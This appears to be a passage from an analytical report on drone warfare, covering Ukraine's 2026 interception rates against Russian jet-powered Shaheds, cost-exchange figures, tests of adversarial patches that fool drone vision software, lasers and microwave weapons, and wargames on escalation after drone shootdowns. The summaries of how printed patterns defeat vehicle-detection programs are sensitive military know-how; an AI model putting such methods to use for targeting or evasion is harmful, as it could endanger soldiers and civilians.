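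The older defences also became less effective. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster drones can cut a gun team's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Many of the jet drones also carry antennas that greatly reduce the effect of false satellite signals.

Russia could make the change quickly because it had started early. It spent the year expanding its main drone plant, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, and bought materials for the airframes from China. It had also used jet-powered Shaheds in small numbers in 2025. Germany had likewise been developing the V-2 for years by the time British gunners could reliably shoot down the V-1.

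Harasym and colleagues accuse Ukraine's political and military leaders of failing to anticipate the jets. The charge is plausible, because Terzi and Khomovska discussed the jets in their report early in 2026 and cited an account of a Ukrainian interceptor shooting one down in November 2025. Ukraine therefore had at least six months to prepare before the large attacks. But ordinary drones were getting through in large numbers that winter, and its leaders probably thought a slower interceptor that was ready for mass production was the better purchase.

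Russia was already developing jet-powered drones while Ukraine's interception rate was falling, so it can't have invented them in response to the interceptors' success in March 2026. That success may still explain why Russia built so many. If ordinary drones had kept getting through at December's rate, Russia would have had less reason to pay for jet engines.

### Ukraine's partial recovery

Ukraine stopped about 55 per cent of the jets in September. By then, more than 60 Ukrainian companies were working on ways to stop them, but only a handful had shown results. At the start of October, manufacturers said that building enough of the new interceptors and training pilots to fly them could take up to six months.

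The interception rate improved sooner than that, mainly because Ukraine used weapons it already had. *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a combination of aircraft, gun turrets and interceptors, none of which could stop the jet drones alone. On 6 December Mykhailo Drapatyi, the commander-in-chief, said Ukraine could stop at least 80 per cent of them. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that F-16s accounted for 40 per cent of the drones shot down but were short of missiles.

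Ukraine therefore regained ground partly by returning to the expensive foreign weapons that interceptor drones were meant to conserve. It also depended on foreign suppliers for communications. At the end of January, SpaceX had begun restricting fast-moving Starlink terminals at Ukraine's request, because Russia was putting them on drones. In October, when some Ukrainian units were already stopping about 80 per cent of the jet-powered drones, restrictions on American satellite services hurt Ukraine instead. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) treats the episode as proof of Ukraine's reliance on American technology. Losing a data link is especially dangerous against a jet-powered drone, because the crew has no time to search for the drone by eye.

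### How many drones got through

Ukraine's general staff published unusually detailed figures for the week of 22 to 28 November. Russia launched more than 1,900 drones, of which 1,126 were jet-powered. Ukraine shot down 871 of the jets, or 77 per cent, and stopped 91 per cent of the other drones. Vivdych calculates that 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones got through (*Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026). Jets made up less than 60 per cent of the launches but nearly four-fifths of the drones that got through. They probably caused an even larger share of the damage, because some of the other 70 were decoys.

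The improvement since September looks much less impressive in absolute numbers. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) reports that Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds of all types that month. It gives interception rates of 66 per cent for jets and 89 per cent for the rest, but not the number of jets. Those rates fit the totals only if about 3,900 of the drones were jets.

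| Period in 2026 | Jets launched per day | Share stopped | Jets not stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 91 | 55% | 41 |
| October | About 126 | 66% | About 43 |
| 22 to 28 November | 161 | 77% | 36 |

Between September and late November, Ukraine cut a jet-powered drone's chance of getting through from 45 to 23 per cent. But Russia increased its launches by about three-quarters, so the number that got through each day fell by only about an eighth. The late-November figures cover a single week and may not represent the whole month, but October was similar: Ukraine's interception rate improved greatly, yet slightly more drones got through.

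Across all types, about 1,600 Shaheds got through in October. The figures for May implied about 640, from more launches, some of them decoys. Fenbert cites United Nations figures showing civilian deaths in October were 95 per cent higher than a year earlier. The jets can't explain all of the increase, because ballistic missiles, glide bombs and short-range drones also kill civilians.

Ukraine did far worse against ballistic missiles. Between September and late November its air force reported shooting down 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) compares this with an estimate by the research group Frontline Data Lab that Russia launched 331. The air force doesn't publish the number of launches, so the 8 per cent interception rate combines two sources, but the rate would still be very low even if the estimate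 were far off.

The main cause was a shortage of Patriot missiles. Zelenskyy said Ukraine was receiving 12 a month, about a quarter of what it had received under President Biden, and the Pentagon was holding up deliveries that European countries had already paid for. The United Arab Emirates had stopped nearly every ballistic missile fired at it that spring with similar equipment but much larger stocks. Ukraine's cheap interceptors can't make up for the shortage because they can't catch ballistic missiles.

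### What each kill costs

The average cost of a kill, including missed shots, is the price of one shot divided by its chance of hitting. Terzi and Khomovska put the price of a small interceptor used against ordinary drones at $3,000 to $5,000. Zelenskyy said in January that some models succeeded up to 90 per cent of the time and others 40 to 50 per cent, and that the overall success rate was about 70 per cent. At $5,000 per interceptor and a 70 per cent success rate, a kill costs about $7,100.

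Estimates of a Shahed's price mostly fall between $20,000 and $50,000. If one costs $35,000, Ukraine spends about 20 cents on interceptors for every dollar Russia spends on Shaheds. Even if only 40 per cent of the interceptors hit, Ukraine spends 36 cents.

The price of the jet drones is harder to establish. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports Zelenskyy's claim that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. If Russia built 3,000 jet drones a month and spent the whole sum on them, each would cost about $330,000. The real price is probably much lower, because the budget also covers loitering munitions.

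The cheapest Western interceptor missile on Kasapoğlu's list costs $450,000, which can serve as an estimate of what the defender pays for each missile fired by a fighter or ground battery.

| | Ordinary drone against interceptor drone | Jet drone against Western missile |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one shot | $5,000 | $450,000 |
| Cost of a kill if 70% of shots hit | $7,100 | $640,000 |
| Price of the attacking drone | $35,000 | $330,000 at most |
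| Cost-exchange ratio | 0.2 | 1.9 or more |

If a jet really costs $100,000, the second ratio rises above six. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that the jets threaten the cheap layer of defence that keeps the rest affordable, and this calculation supports her. The table shows the worst case for Ukraine, because guns and interceptor drones shoot down some of the jets. Cherevashenko also said that Ukraine was testing missiles that cost much less than the jets they would shoot down. These missiles would bring the ratio below one unless most of them missed.

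Whether a kill is worth its cost depends on the damage it prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that each drone that gets through does $1 million of damage on average. Using interceptors to stop 91 of 100 ordinary drones costs Ukraine about $650,000 and prevents $91 million of damage. Using missiles to stop 77 of 100 jet-powered drones costs about $50 million and prevents $77 million. Both are worth the cost, but if the average damage were only $500,000, the missiles would cost more than the damage they prevented, while the interceptors would still cost far less. This leaves out the lives saved and the possibility that a missile used on a jet-powered drone will be needed later for a more dangerous target.

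Russia faces a similar choice between jets and ordinary drones. At late November's rates, a jet was about two and a half times as likely to get through, so buying jets got more drones through for the money only if each cost less than about $90,000. In September, 45 per cent of jets got through. If the rate for ordinary drones was the same as in late November, the limit then would have been about $175,000. Ukraine's recovery may have removed much of the jets' price advantage, even though almost as many got through. Russia might still prefer jets because they use up scarce missiles.

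### How far to trust the figures

Almost every interception rate for this campaign comes from Ukraine's government or armed forces. Terzi and Khomovska give a figure of 81 per cent for December 2025 and Kossov gives 80.2, but neither independently confirms the other, since such figures ultimately depend on Ukrainian official reports. Russia couldn't easily supply better figures, because one-way drones don't return and it often can't tell whether one crashed, lost its way or hit something.

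Officials also count different things. h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) ("Ukrainian defence forces neutralised 83% of Russian drones in the week of 22–28 November") gives a total that covers drones "shot down or suppressed". A suppressed drone has been sent off course by jamming, and it can still come down on a house. The total also includes Gerbera and Parodiya decoys. If decoys are easier to hit than real Shaheds, shooting them down raises the interception rate without preventing any damage. The rate also falls when crews recognise a decoy and let it pass, even though this causes no damage.

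The rates for ordinary drones vary more than these differences can easily explain. The official figure for October was 89 per cent. UNN's *Україна перехоплює до 99% російських ударних дронів, але ворог готує нову загрозу* (2026) ("Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones, but the enemy is preparing a new threat") gave 95 to 99 per cent on 21 November, and the general staff's figure for the following week was 91 per cent. Two weeks later, Drapatyi said 95 to 100 per cent, depending on the weather. Of the roughly 770 ordinary drones and decoys in that November week, about 70 would get through at an interception rate of 91 per cent and about eight at 99 per cent.

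Single-day results are an even less reliable guide, partly because officials have more reason to announce a record than a bad night. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 146 of 174 jet drones, or 84 per cent, in 12 hours on 30 September. Two days earlier Zelenskyy had put the average for large attacks at 57 per cent. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepts over 83% of Russian jet drones* (2026) reports a similar rate on 1 October, but the rate for the whole month was 66 per cent.

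The number of jets is uncertain. Harasym and colleagues count about 350 in June, but the count is about 450 in data Reuters obtained, perhaps because those data include every drone flying faster than 240 kilometres an hour. Ukrainian intelligence said by September that Russia was already building about 3,000 jets a month, but in November UNN described that number as a plan. In late November Russia was launching jets at a rate of about 4,800 a month, so it was either using up a stockpile or building more than about 3,000 a month.

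Ukraine's government has reasons to exaggerate both its success, to reassure the public, and its difficulties, to support its requests to allies for missiles. Drapatyi did both at the same press conference. The admission that nearly half of the jets were getting through in September is more credible than the figures for record days. The slow rise from 55 to 66 to 77 per cent is more credible than the exact level at any point, because the rise is based on longer periods and fits what crews and manufacturers were saying at the time.

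### More interceptors against faster drones

Events up to May 2026 roughly fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which growing investment helps the attacker first and the defender later. Russia's larger attacks lowered the interception rate in 2025, and the rate recovered when Ukraine could put interceptors along most of the drones' usual routes. But hundreds of drones still got through each month, so Ukraine never reached full saturation.

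The model assumes that the weapons stay the same, but Russia changed them, and a faster drone leaves much less time to intercept it. Suppose a crew gets its warning when a drone is 15 kilometres away and needs one minute to launch an interceptor. An ordinary drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers that distance in five minutes, so the interceptor has four minutes in the air and can fly 20 kilometres. A jet-powered drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers it in less than two minutes, so the interceptor can fly only 4 kilometres. With a fifth of the reach, each crew can protect about a twenty-fifth of the area.

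To cover the same ground, Ukraine would then need about 25 times as many crews, earlier warning, or a faster interceptor. Buying more of the old interceptors would help very little. Building at scale helped Ukraine until Russia changed its drones, after which much of what Ukraine had built was useful only against the older ones. Ukraine still had to keep those interceptors because Russia went on launching hundreds of ordinary drones a week.

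Ukraine intercepted 90 per cent of drones for about three months before jet-powered drones arrived in large numbers. Six months later, it was still intercepting only about 80 per cent of the jet-powered ones. Samuel Bendett expects cheap, fast interceptors to eventually cancel out Russia's advantage. According to Mukhina, Russia is already developing drones that fly at 800 kilometres an hour, and Ukraine says it is working on ways to stop them.

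## Tests of attacks on machine vision and of counter-drone weapons

When software steers a drone or picks its target from a camera image, jamming the radio no longer helps, so the defender has to destroy the drone or make the software misread the image. How well either works is hard to measure at the front because crews rarely learn why a drone missed. Tests on streets, firing ranges and computers are less realistic, but the testers know the number of targets and can change one thing at a time.

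Defenders can mislead machine vision in three ways. Concealment, such as nets, branches or smoke, hides the features that the software relies on. A decoy displays those features where there is no real target. An adversarial pattern leaves a vehicle in plain sight but uses computer-generated colours and shapes to make recognition software fail.

Concealment and patterns usually cause misses, while decoys cause false alarms. Recognition software gives each possible object a confidence score between 0 and 1 and reports it only if the score passes a threshold, often 0.5. With a lower threshold, the software detects more of the hidden vehicles but also accepts more decoys, so a drone's designer can't solve both problems by adjusting the threshold alone.

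In computer science, the "attacker" is the person who displays a pattern to fool a vision system. In the drone war, that person is usually the one under attack, so "defender" here always means the side the drone is targeting.

### The Pentagon's first study

The Pentagon ordered a study of counter-autonomy in June 2018 (Inside Defense), before most of these drones existed. The resulting report, by the Defense Science Board (2020), a committee that advises the Pentagon, is now mainly of historical interest, but its definition of counter-autonomy is broad enough to still apply. It covers anything that makes an autonomous system fail in its mission, including physical destruction, confused sensors, corrupted training data, hacking, and persuading the operator to stop trusting the machine. The board also pointed out that a weapon needn't be fully autonomous to be vulnerable, because any autonomous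 function can be attacked. Today's terminal guidance is one such function.

The board found that the American government was putting great effort into building autonomous systems and very little into defeating other countries' systems, apart from its many programmes against drones. It recommended appointing a senior official for counter-autonomy, independent of those in charge of autonomy and equal to them in rank. It also recommended a mock enemy force equipped with autonomous systems, teams to look for weaknesses, and tests of American systems throughout their service life. These tests were part of what it called "counter-counter autonomy", which means protecting one's own systems against counter-autonomy.

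### Printed patterns outdoors

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested patterns against YOLOv3, an older but widely used detection program that they had trained to find cars from above. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of the program, the best case for the defender. In simulation, a pattern on a car's roof cut the program's confidence score by 73 per cent on average, and patterns on the ground around the car cut it by 86 per cent.

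Outdoors, by contrast, roof patterns worked better than ground patterns. From a height of about 40 metres, roof patterns cut the program's confidence by 66 to 80 per cent, while ground patterns cut it by 57 per cent for one car and 25 per cent for another. Woo and Lee think this is because a roof pattern moves with the car, while small errors in placement or viewpoint can spoil a ground pattern. From a drone at about 60 metres, a roof pattern cut confidence by 79 per cent in shade, but by only 49 and 25 per cent in two tests in sunlight. If the program's confidence started at 0.9, a cut of 79 per cent would lower it to 0.19 and hide the car, but a cut of 25 per cent would lower it only to 0.68, and the program would still report the car.

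*CDUPatch* (2025) describes patterns meant to defeat visible and infrared cameras together. In simulation, they made four detection programs miss 58 to 70 per cent of the vehicles in one set of drone images. The figure fell to between 45 and 57 per cent when each pattern was tried on programs it hadn't been designed for. With random patterns, it was 2 to 11 per cent. In outdoor tests with commercial drones, cars carrying the designed patterns went undetected at roughly 10 to 100 metres.

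Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, got much weaker results. They tried a printable pattern on four detection programs, which draw a box round each vehicle, and seven segmentation programs, which label every pixel. In simulation, its success against one segmentation program that they had designed it to fool fell steeply with height:

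| Height of the camera | Success rate, seen from nearly overhead |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 metres | 69% |
| 30 to 40 metres | 18% |
| 40 to 50 metres | 7% |
| 50 to 63 metres | 4% |

The pattern's success rate ranged from 1 to 88 per cent from nearly overhead, depending on the program, and the pattern never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from directly overhead. Lighting made less difference, with success rates of 17 per cent in the morning, 12 at midday and 11 in the evening. On the four detection programs, the pattern did at most 2.6 percentage points better than an ordinary decal of the same size.

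Shrestha and colleagues then printed the pattern, stuck it on two model cars and photographed them from distances equivalent to about 21 to 49 metres. The pattern failed in all 21 usable comparisons. With 95 per cent confidence, that result rules out only success rates above 13.3 per cent. The simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the test was too small to show whether printing had weakened the pattern. The researchers make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

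The two more optimistic papers also have weaknesses. Woo and Lee tested one program and three cars, and their table of outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so some of the measurements may be older than the paper. *CDUPatch* gives the distances at which its patterns worked outdoors, which is less informative than a success rate.

Even an unoptimised object on a vehicle's roof can make detection software miss the vehicle often. In Woo and Lee's simulation, a random roof pattern cut the program's accuracy score from 56 to 20 out of 100. The best-performing kind of pattern they tested, or one close to it, cut the score to 6. Shrestha and colleagues found that between half and nine-tenths of their pattern's apparent success against detection programs came from the mere presence of a decal. An army without computer scientists might therefore get some of the same protection by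 breaking up a vehicle's outline, at least against software that has not been trained on vehicles altered this way.

A pattern for general use is also much weaker than one made for a single picture. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, a printable pattern fitted to one image erased 26 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered, while one designed to work on every vehicle and from every height erased 3 per cent. Soldiers can't know in advance what image a drone will take, so they would have to use the weaker kind.

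The distances make these patterns less promising for soldiers than the headline rates suggest. In Ukraine, terminal guidance can take control of a drone several hundred metres from the target. A drone diving at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 60 metres in about two seconds, so a pattern that works only at that range would have to break a lock the drone already has. These experiments mostly scored images one at a time and don't show whether a pattern could break a lock. Nets, smoke and decoys can work from farther away, and they can also deceive human pilots.

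### Making the software harder to fool

*CDUPatch* suggests that adding an infrared camera, an obvious answer to adversarial patterns, is not enough. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review, argues that tests on ordinary cameras are a poor guide to systems that combine visible and infrared images, and that researchers should test the combination. A second camera still makes it harder for the defender to fool the system. Without the step that accounted for infrared, the CDUPatch pattern's success rate against one program on infrared images fell from 74 to 21 per cent. The patterns also rely on sunlight to warm their colours unevenly, so they would probably do worse at night.

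Another approach is to train the software differently. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, blacked out the background in some of their training images so the program would learn the cars, and put random patterns on the cars so it would learn to ignore such patterns. They had only 780 training images. They measured the program's average confidence in cars that were actually there.

| | Ordinary retraining | Other defences tested | ARMOR |
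|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.96 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.92 |
| Pattern designed without knowledge of the defence | 0.36 | 0.31–0.48 | 0.73 |
| Pattern designed to beat the defence | 0.14 | 0.14–0.30 | 0.62 |

The last row matters most because many defences fail once an attacker has studied them. ARMOR kept most of its advantage. Wang and colleagues also tried five variations on the attack, and the strongest lowered average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. Someone who knew the defence could therefore still hide many cars, though far fewer than with the other methods. Even at an average of 0.62, scores varied enough that perhaps a quarter of the cars would fall below 0.5.

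Printed patterns on real car roofs gave similar results, with an average confidence of 0.75 for ARMOR and 0.38 for ordinary retraining. But those patterns were designed without knowledge of the defence, so the hardest test was run only on a computer. Wang and colleagues took their street footage and basic attack from Du's study, so their results and Woo and Lee's are not fully independent.

The improvement had drawbacks. When toy cars moved fast enough to blur, ARMOR's confidence with no pattern present was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary retraining. An earlier version, from partway through training, resisted patterns almost as well as the final one but reported many cars that weren't there. A final round of training with complete images corrected this. In a weapon, false detections would make decoys more effective and put civilians at greater risk.

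### Retraining software and rebuilding hardware

An army can change software faster than it can redesign a camera or an airframe, and it may need little data to do so. At TNO, a Dutch defence research institute, Stein, Eker and colleagues trained a program to recognise 15 types of military vehicle from 24 pictures of each (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026). The program did much worse when branches or nets covered the vehicles. The researchers then used image-generating AI to add camouflage to the training pictures and retrained it. Its accuracy score rose by 20 points out of 100 for vehicles under foliage and by 14 for vehicles under nets, although it had never trained on a real picture of a camouflaged vehicle.

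Retraining worked less well against multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The score rose by only 4.4 points, and only after the researchers had adjusted the image generator with 14 real examples. Such pictures are so scarce that Stein and colleagues found test images for only four of the 15 vehicle types. All their pictures were taken from the ground, mostly close up, which is an easier test than finding a small vehicle from a drone overhead. In these pictures, the program usually found the vehicle but confused one type with another.

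Collecting data from combat will often take longer than training. When a pilot loses a drone to jamming, he notices and can tell the manufacturer. A drone that flies without a link and destroys itself sends back no pictures, so its maker may not learn that a net or decoy fooled it, or how. Drones on fibre-optic cables don't have this problem, because a person watches the video until the end. Flying without a link protects a drone from jamming but may slow its maker's response to the next countermeasure.

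Defenders can learn more from a failure if they recover the drone. Ukrainian investigators found code in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage that showed what the software could recognise. With a working copy of such software, engineers could test camouflage and decoys before anyone used them. The simulations suggest that this would help, because patterns usually do better against a program that their designers have studied. The benefit would last until the attacker changed the software, so attackers have a reason to update it often or use several versions at once.

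Testing takes time as well. A new version has to recognise camouflaged tanks without attacking tractors, and it may get worse at something nobody thought to check, as ARMOR did with blurred cars. An army that skips those tests can respond in days, but it puts civilians and its own soldiers at risk.

Hardware changes don't always take much longer than retraining if an army can buy the parts, as Ukraine did with thermal cameras. Defenders can adapt faster than either, since soldiers can cut branches or hang a net in an hour. Retraining can plausibly match a new pattern within weeks, but it will have trouble keeping up with thousands of soldiers who each improvise something different.

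### Where a deceived weapon goes

A drone that fails to recognise a tank may fly on and crash, or it may select another target. If it is searching an area for vehicles and a military truck is well hidden, a farmer's lorry could be the best match. *Swords and Shields* warns that, at the extreme, manipulation could cause autonomous weapons to fire on friendly forces. Jamming also sends weapons astray, but a weapon with misled software is more likely to hit something because it steers towards the target it has selected.

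In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik imagines an occupying army's automatic sentry guns shooting dozens of civilians on their way home from a market. To discredit the occupier, its opponent had given the civilians toy turtles with markings that made the guns' software classify the toys as rifles. Researchers at MIT have made a real plastic turtle that Google's image software consistently classified as a rifle.

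Kwik considers most countermeasures ordinary acts of defence, like laying a smokescreen. Whoever hacks a drone and turns its weapons on civilians is clearly responsible for the deaths. Misleading the software falls between these cases, because the defender influences the weapon without controlling it, and each side can blame the other. Kwik proposes judging a countermeasure by what its user knew and intended. In the turtle story, handing out the toys would itself be an attack, and it would be illegal because its purpose was to harm civilians. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, the full version of his argument, bases the test on foreseeable harm.

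Foreseeability is a reasonable test for a person placing a decoy, who can avoid putting it next to a school, but it is harder to apply to a swarm. Kwik describes false messages that disrupt coordination between drones, in which case neither side may be able to predict what the swarm will do. Boothby, in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, asks what happens if one side's automated defence interferes with the other side's AI and so causes an attack on civilians. He also asks whether international criminal law could sensibly apply in such a case if the evidence were available, and leaves the question open. The evidence would often be unavailable, because the explosion may destroy the computer that selected the target.

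### Lasers, microwaves and swarms

Weapons that destroy a drone or disable its electronics avoid some of these problems, because they don't depend on how its software interprets an image. Armies already have combat results for guns and interceptor drones, so trials are most useful for lasers and high-powered microwaves. A laser heats one drone at a time until a part fails. A microwave weapon emits a burst of radio energy that can disrupt the electronics of several drones at once, even if the drones don't use a radio link.

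The published results are impressive but come mostly from governments and manufacturers. Ruitenberg (2025), in *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*, reports a government statement that the weapon hit several drones at once, with almost instant effect. The government also said the weapon had brought down two swarms in one engagement and more than 100 drones across all its trials, at ranges up to a kilometre. In August 2025 the American manufacturer Epirus said its Leonidas microwave weapon had stopped all 61 drones in a demonstration in Indiana, 49 of them at once.

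Epirus stopped 49 of the 61 drones with a single burst, which counts as only one test of the weapon. Even if it stopped the other 12 one by one, it carried out 13 tests. A perfect score in 13 tests is good evidence of a success rate above only about 79 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for a perfect score in 61 separate tests.

Lasers are limited instead by the time they need to destroy each drone. Suppose a laser reaches 2 kilometres and needs four seconds per drone. Ordinary attack drones flying straight at it at 180 kilometres an hour are within range for 40 seconds, so it can destroy ten. Jet-powered drones at 500 kilometres an hour are within range for 14 seconds, so it can destroy only three. Fog and rain also weaken the beam. UAS Magazine's *Navy researchers demonstrate laser system that beams power and counter drones* describes a field test in bad weather in which one laser both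 countered drones and transmitted electrical power, but the account comes from the US Naval Research Laboratory, which built the system.

Some armies combine several weapons against drones. Albon (2024), in *Leonardo, BlueHalo demo counter-drone system on Army Stryker*, reports a company demonstration of an armoured vehicle that can track several drones and attack them with both physical and directed-energy weapons. Tests of one swarm against another are much rarer. In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had teams from three military academies fly swarms of up to 25 drones against one another in California. The hits were simulated, so the contest tested tactics and coordination more than weapons.

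*The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles) says that directed-energy weapons, after decades of hype, may offer a cheaper way to stop drones. The Pentagon is now testing how they perform in regular use. In October 2026 it chose three lasers and the Leonidas microwave weapon for a trial programme. *Pentagon selects four directed-energy systems for counter-drone pilot* (Singsit, 2026) describes the programme as an assessment for homeland defence, and *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026) says that it will also collect information on costs. Matt Ross, who directs the task force in charge, said there was "no silver bullet" against drones. Before lasers could be used near airliners, the task force had to test their safety with the civil aviation authority, which judged the risk minimal.

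In a demonstration, the organisers choose the drones and the day, and the crew usually knows that an attack is coming. A longer trial will show more about maintenance, weather and training, but it still won't include an opponent who responds to losses by sending different drones the next week. Russia replaced many of its slow drones with jet-powered ones within months.

Trials also cannot show how a defence performs at scale. Russia launched an average of more than 200 Shaheds a day in October 2026, against targets all over Ukraine. A weapon with a range of a kilometre can protect a power station but not the lines leading from it, and a country that bought hundreds of these weapons would need crews, spare parts and warning radars for all of them. Ukraine ran short of these for its interceptor drones, although individual interceptors had worked well.

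## Wargames and survey experiments on escalation

Trials can show whether a weapon stops a drone, but not how the drone's owner will react to losing it. Real cases are few and differ in many ways at once, so researchers use wargames, in which people play the decision-makers in an invented crisis, and survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of the same question.

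The most useful wargames for this purpose compare the loss of a drone with the loss of a crewed aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or with drones, to seven teams. Each team played American military planners helping a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. In the scenario, a Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls on Katunia's side of the border.

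Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for its commander.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

All three teams that lost a crew chose military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. One of the three targeted a single missile site, another targeted some aircraft hangars, and the third would hit any Katunian forces that obstructed the recovery of the bodies. Two of the three teams also planned to send troops into Katunia to bring the bodies back.

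The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, a higher state of alert or a show of force. They joked about the loss, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But none of them wanted to ignore the attack, because they thought doing so would invite more attacks. One team planned to send fighter jets to escort later drones, which would put pilots back within range of Katunia's missiles.

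Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistics, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the split. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever they had lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that all three would be in the crewed group. Four teams are too few to show how rare strikes are after the loss of a drone. If a quarter of all such teams would choose a strike, there would still be about a one in three chance that none of the four did.

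For his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked 78 military officers how the United States should respond after a rival shot down one of its reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. They chose from five options, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site.

| What the officers read | Chose an airstrike | Chose an airstrike or a show of force |
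|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 57% | 81% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 26% | 68% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 32% | 53% |
| Drone | 21% | 37% |

Only about 20 officers read each version, so the difference in airstrikes between the last two rows amounts to two officers. A survey of 1,609 members of the American public is stronger evidence. Between 15 and 17 per cent of them wanted an airstrike when the pilot had been rescued, compared with 6 to 10 per cent when the aircraft was a drone. People seem to take an attack on a crewed aircraft more seriously even if nobody dies, perhaps because the attacker was willing to kill. Lin-Greenberg later found the same pattern among 158 American officers.

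The loss of a drone therefore provokes less retaliation, but about a fifth of the officers in the first survey still wanted to bomb the missile site.

### Sent more often, shot at more often

The same 28 players also chose aircraft for a reconnaissance mission near the border. Six of the seven teams sent only a drone, and the seventh paired a drone with a crewed plane. In a survey about destroying a rival's chemical weapons plant, 63 per cent of officers said they would launch the mission with drones, 31 per cent with crewed bombers and 8 per cent with special forces. Lin-Greenberg had told them that the risk of attack and the chance of success were the same in each case. Members of the public were about equally willing to launch the mission with any of the three, so the preference for drones may be stronger among officers.

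Officers are also more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft. When an armed enemy aircraft approached a base and ignored radio calls, 51 per cent were prepared to shoot it down if it was a drone, but only 10 per cent if it was a crewed jet. In a wargame with a similar intruder, teams facing a jet looked for innocent explanations, such as that the pilot was lost, defecting or unable to use his radio. Teams facing a drone were more likely to assume that it was hostile.

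One fighter pilot pointed out that warning shots have little effect on a drone, since nobody is on board to see them. His team went straight from interception to shooting the drone down. Other teams also skipped steps that would have given a crewed aircraft a chance to turn back. An autonomous drone may not have a pilot on the ground either, in which case a warning would go unnoticed unless the drone's software was designed to recognise it.

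In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones will make military confrontations more frequent but that these confrontations are unlikely to escalate. In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) writes that his results should ease the concerns of drone pessimists. He has since developed the argument as "The Remote Revolution", which he presented at Boston University in February 2026. According to Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg now calls the weaker retaliation an "escalation control effect" and the greater willingness to start confrontations a "moral hazard effect". He thinks that together they make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense.

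But his survey figures don't show which effect is larger. A retaliatory airstrike requires one side to send an aircraft, the other to shoot it down, and the first to hit back. Multiplying the officers' answers to the three questions gives a rough idea of how often all three would happen.

| | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Would launch the mission | 63% | 31% |
| Would shoot down an intruder | 51% | 10% |
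| Would answer a shootdown with an airstrike | 21% | 57% |
| All three | 7% | 2% |

On these numbers, drones would lead to nearly four times as many airstrikes as crewed aircraft, although each drone shootdown is much less likely to cause one. This calculation is only an illustration, and it isn't Lin-Greenberg's. The three questions described different missions, and the crewed column assumes that the pilot dies. But his more hopeful conclusion depends on how few officers want to retaliate for a lost drone. For drones to cause fewer airstrikes than crewed aircraft, that share would have to be below about 6 per cent. The wargame result of none in four is compatible with both 6 per cent and 21 per cent.

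The stakes were also hypothetical, and Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that this may make players more willing to take risks. This should affect both groups, so it is less of a problem for comparing drones with crewed aircraft than for the calculation above, which depends on how high each percentage is.

### What a defender can infer

If shooting down a machine provokes little response, active defence is a relatively safe answer to an incursion, because a gun, an interceptor drone or a jammer can stop the intruder without killing anyone. One of Lin-Greenberg's teams considered jamming but dropped the idea because nothing in the scenario suggested that its side had the equipment. By contrast, strikes on drone pilots, launch sites or factories usually kill people, and the experiments give every reason to expect a harsher response when that happens.

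Moral hazard makes shooting down drones less safe than it first appears. A government that risks losing only a machine has less reason to hold it back, so a defender who shoots down every intruder may still see more of them. Each incident is another chance for an accident, such as wreckage falling on a town. Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated losses to bring stronger responses from the drones' owner, and he thinks states with few drones may reach that point sooner.

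American officers may be unusually calm about losing a drone because the US Air Force owns many. One participant called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". Lin-Greenberg suggests running the games with players from other countries and with civilian officials, who often make the final decision about using force and may pay more attention to public opinion.

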